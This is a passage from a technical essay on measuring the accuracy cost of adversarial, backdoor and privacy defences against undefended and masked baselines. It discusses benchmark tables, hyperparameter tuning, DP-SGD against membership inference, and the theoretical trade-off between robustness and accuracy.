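The constant classifier suggests that a defence should at least be more accurate than a model that is secure for trivial reasons. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) turned this idea into a test in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*. They work with tables that mix numbers and categories, such as the age of an account and the type of a payment card, where an attacker can change some columns but not others.

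Each defence is compared with two reference models, an undefended model and a masked model. For the masked model, the developer sets to zero every feature that the attacker can change, both in training and in use. This makes the model trivially robust, because the attacker cannot influence its output, but it can still learn from the remaining features. A useful defence has to be more robust than the undefended model and more accurate than the masked one. If it fails either test, one of the reference models is a better choice.

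| Task | Attacker can change | Undefended accuracy | Masked accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting Twitter bots | Account age, likes, retweets | 77.5% | 77.3% | 0.2 |
| Spotting payment fraud | Card type, email domain, device type | 75.5% | 68.5% | 7.0 |
| Predicting loan defaults | 28 of 33 features | 68.0% | 55.6% | 12.4 |

The last column gives the largest accuracy loss a defence can have before masking becomes the better option. For Twitter bots this limit is close to zero, so Kireev and colleagues did not test their defences on that task. Attack results could not have shown this, since a defence might have stopped every attack and still been a worse option than masking.

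In the other two tasks, adversarial training failed once on accuracy and once on protection. On payment fraud, training against an attacker with a budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that masking was preferable. On loan defaults, the same kind of training kept accuracy above the masked model's but did little against attackers who choose their targets for profit, and at one setting it increased their profit. Training designed to counter profit-seeking attackers did better, in one case lowering attack success by 40% without affecting accuracy.

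The test is harder to pass when the trivially robust model is more accurate. In the usual image setting, the attacker can change every pixel, so masking leaves no input and the second reference model is just the constant classifier. That classifier scores 1% on CIFAR-100, so even AIBD, at about 3%, passes.

Mixing the two reference models at random, as with the two settings on the earlier trade-off curve, gives a stricter test with no extra work. If each model handles half of the payments, average accuracy is 72.0%, and half of the attacks that would have worked fail, at least on the first attempt. A defence with 71% accuracy that stops 40% of those attacks is above both floors but does worse than the random mix on both measures.

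### Can accuracy wait until the defence has survived?

Supporters of the attack-first view can accept all this and still put accuracy second, because careful accuracy measurements are wasted if an adaptive attack then breaks the defence.

Whether this order saves effort depends on what each test costs and how many defences it eliminates. Let the attack evaluation cost *A* hours and eliminate a share *a* of defences, and let the accuracy test cost *C* hours and eliminate a share *c*. If the two results are independent, starting with the attacks takes less time on average when

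*A*/*a* < *C*/*c*,

that is, when the attacks take fewer hours per defence eliminated. Suppose the attack evaluation takes 100 hours and eliminates 80% of defences, or 125 hours for each one eliminated. A quick accuracy check that takes one hour and eliminates 10% needs only 10 hours for each, so it should go first. If the accuracy test instead means 500 hours of work by human raters, it needs 5,000 hours for each, and the attacks should go first.

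A first accuracy check on a defended classifier is usually quick, because it takes one pass over a test set once the model exists. Getting that model can be most of the work. Carlini and colleagues mention an earlier re-examination of published defences in which the researchers spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than attacking them. Measurements that take much more work, such as those that require training matched undefended models on several datasets, can reasonably wait.

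Assuming independence is also optimistic, because defences that damage the model tend to do well against attacks. The models that pass an attack evaluation may therefore include a higher proportion of damaged ones than the models that entered it. A developer who tunes a defence's strength on attack results alone makes this worse, since increasing the strength nearly always improves those results.

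Stopping attacks also doesn't settle whether a defence is worth using. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents based on small language models, stopped all 13,935 attacks in its evaluation. Under attack, the defended agents completed 29.0% of their users' tasks, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding explicit warnings to the prompt reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% on a set of especially vulnerable tasks. But the score for completed user tasks rose by 42.4 points for one model and fell by 16.9 for another.

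Testing against attacks first wastes the most effort in the case Carlini and colleagues raise, where attacks are so rare and do so little harm that any loss of accuracy may be too much. Under the earlier formula for expected harm, even a perfect defence prevents harm equal to at most *qh* ordinary errors per input, where *q* is the share of inputs that are attacks and *h* is the number of ordinary errors that do as much harm as one successful attack. A defence therefore can't be worth having if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by more than *qh*/(1 − *q*), expressed as a fraction.

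If one input in 10,000 is an attack (*q* = 0.0001) and a successful attack is as bad as 10 ordinary errors (*h* = 10), the limit on acceptable accuracy loss is about 0.1 percentage points. A tester can then reject, without running any attacks, a defence that lowers accuracy by half a point. If *h* is 10,000, the limit rises to about 100 points, so accuracy alone can't rule out any defence and the decision depends on the attack results. Both *q* and *h* are hard to estimate, and attacks may become more common once people learn that a model is undefended, so it is sensible to calculate the limit for a range of values.

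## Which undefended model should serve as the baseline?

Adversarial training makes a good test case because researchers have published hundreds of adversarially trained classifiers along with their accuracy on clean images. However, they rarely publish the accuracy of a comparable undefended model. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, note that adversarial training often lowers accuracy compared with standard training, but their main tables compare only defended models. On CIFAR-10, their method classifies 83.69% of clean images correctly with a ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, compared with 82.92% for plain adversarial training. Bunzel gives a figure of 93.02% for an undefended ResNet-18. Against that baseline, the new method recovers about 0.8 of the roughly 10 percentage points that adversarial training loses.

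At least five kinds of baseline could supply the missing number.

| Baseline | Question | Who would ask it |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and recipe | What did the defence do to this model? | A researcher developing the defence |
| Same architecture, published score | Roughly the same, without training anything | Someone surveying many papers |
| Best undefended model of the same year | How far behind the field was the defended model when it came out? | Someone tracking progress |
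| Best undefended model ever | How much accuracy does a user give up by choosing the defended model today? | A buyer who could use any model |
| Median of a leaderboard | How does the model compare with a typical published one? | A buyer who would otherwise take an ordinary model |

To isolate the effect of a defence, the baseline must be an undefended model with the same architecture and training recipe. For backdoor removal, the equivalent is a matching model that was never poisoned. With any other baseline, the measured loss also includes differences between networks or training methods. In the most extreme case in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 data, a defended model is 54.77 points less accurate than the best undefended one, but it has only five layers and 44.73% clean accuracy. Such a network would be far less accurate than the best model even without a defence. The loss is still real for a buyer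 who could have used the best model instead.

Researchers sometimes use the most accurate model to date as an informal baseline. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, contrast a best clean accuracy of about 100% on CIFAR-10 with a best robust accuracy of barely 70%. That gap combines the shortfall in clean accuracy with the drop under attack. Their own model, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, is 5.82 points behind the best undefended model before any attack and loses another 19.97 points under attack.

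### The VanillaBench comparison

VanillaBench, Bunzel's study, covers 186 defended models from 2018 to 2024, drawn from four RobustBench rankings that Bunzel calls tracks. Three tracks limit the change to each pixel. The fourth, ℓ2, limits the overall change to a CIFAR-10 image. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of all squared changes may be at most 0.5.

Bunzel trained no new models and took the best and median scores from Papers with Code, a website that collects published benchmark results. For the architecture matches, Bunzel looked up each network by hand in public model collections and the original papers. This produced a match for 184 of the 186 models, but only 90 are exact. The other 94 are related networks with a known score.

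The table gives the average accuracy cost in percentage points against each baseline.

| Track | Models | Best ever | Best of the year | Median | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per pixel | 98 | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.70 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per pixel | 38 | 29.47 | 29.40 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
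| ImageNet, 4 steps per pixel | 30 | 17.88 | 17.76 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Defended models lose accuracy on average whichever baseline Bunzel uses, but the loss is 1.6 to 2.2 times as large against the best undefended model as against one with a matched architecture. On ImageNet, more than half of the 17.88-point loss against the best model comes from comparing it with older or smaller networks.

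Using the year's best undefended model as the baseline gives almost the same result as using the best ever, because the record scores were set by 2020 on both CIFAR sets and in 2022 on ImageNet. The median, however, depends on which models people happened to submit. The ImageNet leaderboard's 105 undefended entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy, and the weakest were given only one or a few examples of each class. The most accurate defended ImageNet model is 1.12 points below the median and 9.52 points below the best.

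### One model, five costs

The most robust model in the ℓ2 track, a WideResNet-70-16, has 95.51% clean accuracy. It has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as a basic network of its type. Its accuracy cost can be negative or close to 4 points, depending on which undefended model serves as the baseline.

| Undefended baseline on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The one undefended model on RobustBench | 94.78% | −0.73 |
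| Bunzel's architecture match | 95.34% | −0.17 |
| WideResNet-28-10, published score | 96.00% | 0.49 |
| Leaderboard median | 98.90% | 3.39 |
| Best of the year, and best ever | 99.50% | 3.99 |

The defended model correctly classifies 17 more images out of 10,000 than the undefended model Bunzel matches it with. But a buyer who could have used the best undefended model gets an error rate of 4.49% instead of 0.50%, about nine times as high.

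The small gain depends on which model replaces the undefended WideResNet-70-16 as the baseline. Bunzel found no published score for that model and used a WideResNet-40-8 instead, which has 40 layers and half the width. Using the WideResNet-28-10, from the same family, would have turned the gain into a loss. With differences this small, the comparison can't show whether the defence reduces accuracy.

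The accuracy lost to one component can also be mistaken for the loss from the whole defence. The ℓ2 leader is an adversarially trained model with an extra step from *MeanSparse* (2024), which replaces small fluctuations in the network's internal signals with their average. In that paper, the step lowers clean accuracy from 95.54% to 95.49% and raises robust accuracy from 84.97% to 87.28%. The 0.05-point drop is measured against a model that was already adversarially trained, so it excludes any accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

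### Errors in the reference scores

Stand-ins distort the results more on CIFAR-100, where they make up 28 of the 38 matches. The most robust model there, also a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy. Bunzel reports a matched cost of 20.21 points for it, which implies a baseline of 95.34%, exactly the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10. The largest matched cost in the track, 34.48 points, also equals 95.34% minus the 60.86% clean accuracy of an earlier defended WideResNet-70-16.

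An undefended WideResNet is very unlikely to reach 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard median is 90.95%, and Bunzel's own reference for the WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%. The CIFAR-100 comparison almost certainly uses a CIFAR-10 score by mistake. Against 80.75%, the most robust model would lose 5.62 points of accuracy instead of 20.21, so the average loss of 17.47 points is probably too high. The 13.96 points from exact matches is more trustworthy, although it covers only ten models.

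The leaderboards also have gaps. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, has trimmed them to 20 to 22 undefended entries for each CIFAR set. They now list 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 score up to 2018, although the paper that introduced WideResNets reported 96.00% in 2016. Defended models from 2018 average 87.14%, which is 6.43 points below the listed record and 8.86 below the WideResNet score. Some of the figure captions in Bunzel's paper also conflict with its tables. One caption puts the clean accuracy of every defended CIFAR-10 model at 64% or less, while the average in the tables is 87.49%. RobustBench's own listings agree with the tables.

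Even an undefended model with the same architecture can be a misleading baseline if it was trained with a different recipe. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose scores from the original training recipes, although improved recipes exist for the same networks. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) lists two undefended ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, one with 76.13% accuracy and one with 80.37%. A defended ResNet-50 with 64.02% clean accuracy is 12.11 points below the first and 16.35 points below the second.

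### Extra training data

About a quarter of the defended CIFAR models in VanillaBench (26.5% in the main CIFAR-10 track and 23.7% on CIFAR-100) used additional real data. Bunzel asks whether the undefended reference should then use additional data too, and reports leaderboard scores with and without models that did. Excluding these models, based on a label in Papers with Code, leaves the best score unchanged on all three datasets. On ImageNet, the best score belongs to CoCa, which was trained on captioned images. ImageNet has no captions, so CoCa must have used additional data and its label must be wrong.

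Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, trained an image generator on the CIFAR images and used its output to train their defended models. Croce and colleagues mark such models as having no extra data, since nobody collected new photographs. But the defended model may have seen 50 million synthetic images, while the standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images.

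All the rows below are adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 models, with figures from Wang, Pang and colleagues' paper.

| Generated images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | 90.90% | 60.86% |
| 1 million, older generator (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) | 92.41% | 63.56% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 94.47% | 70.21% |
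| 50 million, newer generator | 95.54% | 75.22% |

The ℓ2 leader adds MeanSparse to the model in the last row. The clean accuracy of the model trained without generated images is 4.44 points below the 95.34% stand-in, while that of the model trained with 50 million is 0.20 points above it. Not all of this improvement comes from the images, because the training runs also differ in length and other details, but the images clearly help. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) likewise reports that synthetic images raised the clean accuracy of defended models by up to 7.8%.

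The bias is easy to write down. Let *U* be the clean accuracy of the undefended model trained on the original images, *U*⁺ its accuracy with the extra images, and *D*⁺ the accuracy of the defended model with the extra images. The usual comparison gives

*U* − *D*⁺ = (*U*⁺ − *D*⁺) − (*U*⁺ − *U*).

The first bracket is the accuracy cost when both models train on the same data. The second is the accuracy the undefended model would have gained from the extra images, so the usual comparison understates the cost by that amount.

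Training on generated images can greatly improve undefended models. In *Conditional Generation from Unconditional Diffusion Models using Denoiser Representations* (2023), generated images raised the accuracy of an undefended ResNeXt-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, from 53.98% to 63.15%. The two other architectures in that experiment also improved. On CIFAR-10, an undefended WideResNet-70-16 with 95.34% accuracy has less room to improve, at most 4.66 points. The accuracy cost of the defence would be −0.20 points if the extra images did not change that model's accuracy, and 4.46 points if they raised it to 100%. Narrowing this range requires training the undefended model on the same images.

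### How a weak baseline hides the cost

Researchers who train their own baseline may train it badly. Security researchers put most of their effort into attacks and defences, and seldom tune the ordinary models they use in experiments. In *SECURITYNET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 910 public image classifiers and compared them with the models used in well-known papers on two attacks, one that identifies training records and one that copies a model. The CIFAR-100 models in those papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, while ordinary benchmark models averaged 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that too little tuning caused the gap, and note that some researchers use a single batch size, learning rate and optimiser throughout.

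Suppose a defended CIFAR-100 model has 67% clean accuracy. That is 2.0 points below a baseline of 69.0% and 11.5 points below one of 78.5%. The 69.0% is an average over models that researchers trained in order to attack them, and their architectures may differ from those of the benchmark models, so the 9.5-point gap between the baselines doesn't measure an error in any published accuracy cost. It does show how low a baseline's accuracy can be in papers that many other researchers rely on.

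Grabinski and colleagues' data contain a more direct example. To study how confident models are in their predictions, they paired 71 defended models from RobustBench with undefended ones. For CIFAR, they trained the undefended models themselves, using one recipe and no external data, even where the defended model had used it. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 has two very different scores in their data, probably because some defended models use a variant of the network with another activation function. The last column below shows the accuracy lost by a defended WideResNet-28-10 from Rebuffi and colleagues, which has 87.33% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

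| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Published score used by Bunzel | 96.00% | 8.67 |
| Grabinski and colleagues, paired with most other defences | 95.10% | 7.77 |
| RobustBench | 94.78% | 7.45 |
| Grabinski and colleagues, paired with this defence | 88.20% | 0.87 |

Three of the baselines agree to within about a point, but the fourth makes the defence appear to reduce accuracy very little. The training recipe is probably the cause. With the same settings, the much larger WideResNet-70-16 reached only 87.91%, while a ResNet-18 reached 94.87%. The best defended WideResNet-70-16 in the list reached 92.23%, which is 4.32 points higher than the undefended one. Grabinski and colleagues don't present these differences as accuracy costs, but anyone who subtracted the columns would conclude that adversarial training often improves accuracy.

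Researchers can catch a poorly trained baseline by comparing its accuracy with the published score for its architecture. If the baseline is several points lower, its training needs fixing before they compare it with the defended model.

### Training both models

Some recent studies train defended and undefended models together, though usually for another purpose. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) includes an undefended CIFAR-10 run that differs from the adversarial runs only in leaving out the altered images. The experiment examines which features a network uses for several classes at once and does not report an accuracy cost. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) examined whether robust models resemble one another. They trained most of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 models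 themselves, with attack limits of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and also 3 on ImageNet100. The model with a limit of 0 is undefended, so a tester can track how much accuracy falls as the defence gets stronger.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports accuracy for both defended and undefended models, but on MNIST, where nearly every model is almost perfect. The undefended model reaches 99.48% and the three defended ones 99.43% to 99.53%. The paper warns that this saturation may hide a loss of accuracy. Its timing results are more useful. The time for adversarial training grows in proportion to the number of steps used to construct each altered image. With ten steps, a defended run needs about eleven gradient computations for every one in ordinary training. Adding an undefended run of the same length would therefore increase the computation by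 only about 9%, which is a weak reason for a team that has already done the adversarial training to leave out the baseline.

A matched baseline for the ℓ2 leader would be an undefended WideResNet-70-16, trained on the same 50 million generated images with the same schedule and tested in the same way. The comparison would then need no stand-in for the undefended model, and both models would have the same training data. Training another pair without the generated images would show whether the extra data reduces the accuracy lost to the defence or simply improves both models. Bunzel lists undefended versions of this network and tests of all models under one protocol as future work.

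Training both models with the same recipe can still be unfair if its settings are tuned only for the defended model. The comparison also doesn't show a buyer what the best alternative would have been. For that, the sensible baseline is the most accurate undefended model the buyer could run. A company that can run CoCa should compare a defended ImageNet model's accuracy with CoCa's 91.0%, whereas a camera maker whose chip can only hold a ResNet-50 should use the best undefended ResNet-50 it can find.

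## Should every method run at default settings or at its best?

Every defence has settings, such as the amount of noise in private training or the strength of the image alterations in adversarial training. Testers comparing defences can use the values published with each method or search for better ones.

Abad and colleagues ran backdoor defences with the default values in each method's official code and called this "the only fair (and realistic)" option. Using defaults requires no search for settings, and anyone can repeat the experiment. It also matches the situation of a user who downloads a defence and has no known attack to tune it against. Most inventors chose their values by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation.

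Default settings suit the data they were chosen on, and nearly three quarters of the surveyed papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10. NAD, the distillation method, did well on CIFAR-100 but severely damaged models on ImageNet. With default settings, nobody can tell whether the method itself fails on large images or only its settings do. Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences. Their guidelines allow tuning if every defence gets the same effort.

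Tuning shows what a method can do, but the result depends on how many settings the tester tries. Suppose all settings of a method are equally good and their measured accuracies differ only by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of ten will look about 0.46 points better than it is, and the best of 100 about 0.75 points better. Researchers who try 100 settings of their own method and ten of a rival's therefore give their own method an advantage of about 0.3 points.

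*SORA* (2026) proposes a faster form of adversarial training. The experimenters spent at least as long tuning many of the rival methods as tuning their own. They also argue that a fast method loses its purpose if it needs a long search for good settings, because a developer might as well use the slower and more reliable original. On this view, the time a defence takes includes the time spent on that search.

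### Small settings in adversarial training

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the training settings for 21 published methods on CIFAR-10. Training ran for 30 to 300 passes over the data, with batches of 32 to 256 images. The papers also used three values of weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero so that it fits the training data less closely.

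Pang and colleagues repeated plain adversarial training with different settings to see how much such choices matter. The table gives results for a WideResNet-34-10. PGD-10 is an attack that makes ten small changes to an image, each chosen to increase the model's error. AutoAttack is the stronger attack package that RobustBench uses.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
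|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| 0.0005, stored averages | 87.38% | 56.04% | 51.93% |

Raising weight decay from its lowest to its highest setting increases robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 7.15 points, but changes clean accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Clean accuracy also changes little in undefended models. Weight decay therefore has little effect on how much accuracy a defence loses, but it can change which of two defences appears to protect better.

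Other settings do change clean accuracy, such as the batch normalisation setting in the last row. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using averages taken either from the current batch or from a stored record. Using the stored averages while generating the altered images raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 points across six architectures and changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

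A third setting shows why the choice of attack matters during tuning. When training a ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues tried stopping the attack on each image soon after it fooled the model. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%, and robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by only 0.36 points. But robust accuracy fell by 2.47 points under AutoAttack, so the new setting had mostly exchanged protection for accuracy.

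Poor settings can also make a good method look weak. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training method that balances the errors a model makes without an attack against those that appear only when an attacker pushes an input across a class boundary. When Pang and colleagues raised its weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.85% to 54.64% and clean accuracy from 85.17% to 85.34%. The retrained models overtook the previous leaders on the AutoAttack ranking.

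The length of training had misled researchers even more. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step) and then declines. On CIFAR-10, models given plain adversarial training misclassified 51.4% of attacked images at the end of training but only 43.2% at their best point. The TRADES paper had reported 43.4%, using code that stopped training one pass through the data after the cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES themselves, the error rate rose from 44.1% at the best point to 50.6% at the end. They conclude that stopping plain adversarial training early matches the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms.

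Rice and colleagues chose these best points using the test set, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic. The TRADES figures were chosen the same way, so comparing the two is fairer than relying on either number alone. Their finding also complicates the matched baseline, because ordinary training usually benefits from running as long as possible. Giving a defended and an undefended model the same number of passes can therefore put one at a disadvantage.

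Later researchers adopted some of these practices. Pang and colleagues recommended a batch size of 128, weight decay of 0.0005 and stored averages, and treated early stopping as a default. Wang, Pang and colleagues kept early stopping in their work with generated images, although they found it matters little when a model trains on 20 million of them. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) follows Pang and colleagues' schedule of 110 passes in some experiments, but uses 200 in others to match the rival methods it is compared with.

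Weight decay still varies between papers. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) uses 0.0001, but starts from pretrained models, for which a different value may be sensible. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) uses 0.00002 and trains from scratch for 200 passes. Its plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 43.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step version of PGD. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 has 48.51% against AutoAttack, a harder test, though its clean accuracy is 1.55 points lower.

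Hou and Liu propose a single network that adjusts to the expected strength of an attack. At the strongest level it reaches 45.16%, which beats their own baseline but not Pang and colleagues' plain baseline from six years earlier. Hou and Liu trained their method and their baseline with the same settings, so comparing the two is informative, but it doesn't show that the new method would beat a well-tuned older one.

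### A well-tuned rival for private training

Aerni and colleagues put the case for tuning most strongly. They tested five defences against membership inference, the attack that tries to work out whether a record was in the training set:

- HAMP trains a model to be less confident and then randomises the confidence scores that users see.
- RelaxLoss stops the training error from falling below a set value.
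- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. For each record, the final model learns only from those that never saw it.
- DFKD trains the final model on synthetic images, labelled by a model that saw the private data.
- SSL learns features from unlabelled images and then fits a simple classifier. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

An average over all records can hide a failure to protect one of them. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with a mock defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and protects everyone else. It passes an average test if the dataset is large enough. Real models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Aerni and colleagues tested 20,000 undefended CIFAR-10 models, with the attack set to wrongly label at most one in 1,000 non-members as members. It identified 4% of members on average but succeeded 99.9%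 of the time on the most exposed image.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so the researchers planted 500 canaries, records designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models per defence and included each canary in the training data of half of them. Mislabelled images make good canaries for most methods. Self-supervised learning (SSL) learns features without labels, so for SSL they used images from ImageNet instead. SELENA's weak point is a mislabelled image with a near-duplicate in the data, because models not trained on one copy may have learned the wrong label from the other.

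They also adapted the attack. HAMP scrambles its confidence scores, so the attacker uses only the predicted labels for 18 shifted or flipped versions of an image. Against SSL, the attacker measures how similar the learned features are for two altered copies of the same image.

To match accuracy, Aerni and colleagues tuned the available privacy settings to give the most protection possible while keeping accuracy at 88% or higher. They did the same for DP-SGD, using recent improvements such as training on several altered copies of each image and averaging the model's parameters over time. This gave ε ≈ 3,558. For a second version at 91%, they cut the noise by a factor of 32 and used much smaller batches, which raised ε to about 180 million. A third version aimed for 92%.

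The table shows clean accuracy in the runs with canaries, the accuracy lost relative to the undefended model in the first row, and the share of members identified at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy cost (points) | Ordinary records, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.10% | – | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP | 88.00% | 6.10 | 2.1% | 28.5% |
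| RelaxLoss | 88.60% | 5.50 | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.11% | 5.99 | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.41% | 5.69 | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD | 91.84% | 2.26 | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.88% | 1.22 | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, 88% | 88.29% | 5.81 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, 91% | 91.12% | 2.98 | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, 92% | 91.79% | 2.31 | 4.8% | 63.2% |

DP-SGD at 91% is more accurate than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both versions of SSL, and leaks less on canaries than any of them. DFKD and SELENA are 0.72 and 1.76 points more accurate than DP-SGD at 91%, but with them the attacker identifies 7.6 and 5.5 times as many canaries. A likely reason for DP-SGD's advantage is that it limits every record's influence at every training step, whereas the other defences each block only some of the ways information can leak.

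The result depends on the stronger attack as well as the stronger baseline, because under the standard test DFKD leaks less than DP-SGD at 91% accuracy. DP-SGD also loses its lead at about 92% accuracy, where it does worse than SELENA on both measures. Aerni and colleagues suspect that no method can protect the most exposed records at such high accuracy. They point to a theoretical argument that a model must memorise some rare examples to classify similar ones correctly.

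The methods shared an 88% requirement but were not tuned equally. HAMP and RelaxLoss kept their original training recipes, which leave out data augmentation, while the DP-SGD and undefended models trained on shifted and flipped images. The missing augmentation may therefore explain some of the roughly 6 points that HAMP and RelaxLoss lose. SELENA ran at its published values because nobody knew how its settings affect privacy. More tuning might have helped all three, but HAMP would need to cut its leakage tenfold to match DP-SGD at 88%.

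### Private training since 2025

Stronger recipes do not always keep their advantage in new settings. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) reran 11 private-training methods that had claimed record results. Their results were consistent with all 11 papers in the original settings, but only seven methods fully kept their improvements on other datasets or architectures. The papers behind the disappointing methods tended to test on few tasks or to report a single run, which can appear to set a record by chance because private training adds noise.

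Their survey also shows that much of the accuracy lost to privacy depends on the training recipe. For CIFAR-10 models trained without outside data at ε between 7 and 8, it lists accuracies from 66.20% to 82.50%. Measured against the same undefended model, the loss is 16.3 points larger for the lowest figure than for the highest, with nearly the same privacy guarantee.

Researchers still disagree about defences that sacrifice less accuracy. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes a loss of utility as inevitable with DP-SGD and notes that ordinary regularisation and data augmentation can greatly reduce attack success, especially when combined. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) ranks regularisation combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, above private training for balancing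 accuracy and privacy. That ranking uses average attack scores, which can miss the most exposed records.

Two newer experiments better isolate the effect of DP-SGD on attacks. *DIME* (2026) trained four image generators on 1,000 face photographs, with the same architecture, training recipe and number of passes over the data. One had no defence, and the others used DP-SGD at ε = 1, 4 and 10. Five attacks, each wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, identified 10.2% to 22.4% of members without the defence and at most 1.8% with it. A generator that had learned very little would also resist the attacks, so a developer would have to compare image quality as well.

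*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) separates clipping from noise in DP-SGD by using a baseline that clips gradients but adds no noise. It then raises the noise in steps, lowering ε from over 100,000 to about 6 to 9. At the highest noise level, all four attacks come close to random guessing.

### Is some loss of accuracy unavoidable?

If better settings can recover accuracy, part of a measured loss comes from how people train defended models. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that another part may be unavoidable. They construct a task with two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time. Each of *d* weak features is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the class, where η is small.

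When *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, the mean moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

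No classifier can do well on both counts. After the attack, the weak features of a +1 input look exactly like those of an unaltered −1 input. In 95% of attacked inputs the strong feature still points to the true class, so these inputs are indistinguishable from unaltered ones with a misleading strong feature, which make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the corresponding attacked inputs right, or 19% of all inputs. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

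robust accuracy ≤ δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

More data doesn't remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because the conflict lies in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues found in experiments on real images that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when there are few training examples, especially on MNIST, but lowers it when there are more.

Training may not find an accurate and fully robust classifier even if one exists. This limits a common reply to the argument, which is that real image classes are too far apart for it to apply. If any two images from different classes differ by more than twice the attacker's limit, such a classifier must exist. It could give each input the label of the nearest original image, since an attacked picture would always be closer to its own original than to any image from another class. But a developer has only the training images, and the nearest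 of those to a new photograph often belongs to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that such classifiers may exist for real benchmarks while current models still rely on features that an attacker can change.

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) offers an explanation that falls between these positions. It constructs tasks in which simple classifiers face a trade-off and more complex ones do not. If the same holds for photographs, larger networks should lose less accuracy. Hou and Liu's experiments give mixed support. Training against the 8-step attacker lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.02 points for a ResNet-18 and 8.97 for the larger WideResNet-28-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger network lost more, 10.02 points compared with 8.90 for the smaller one.

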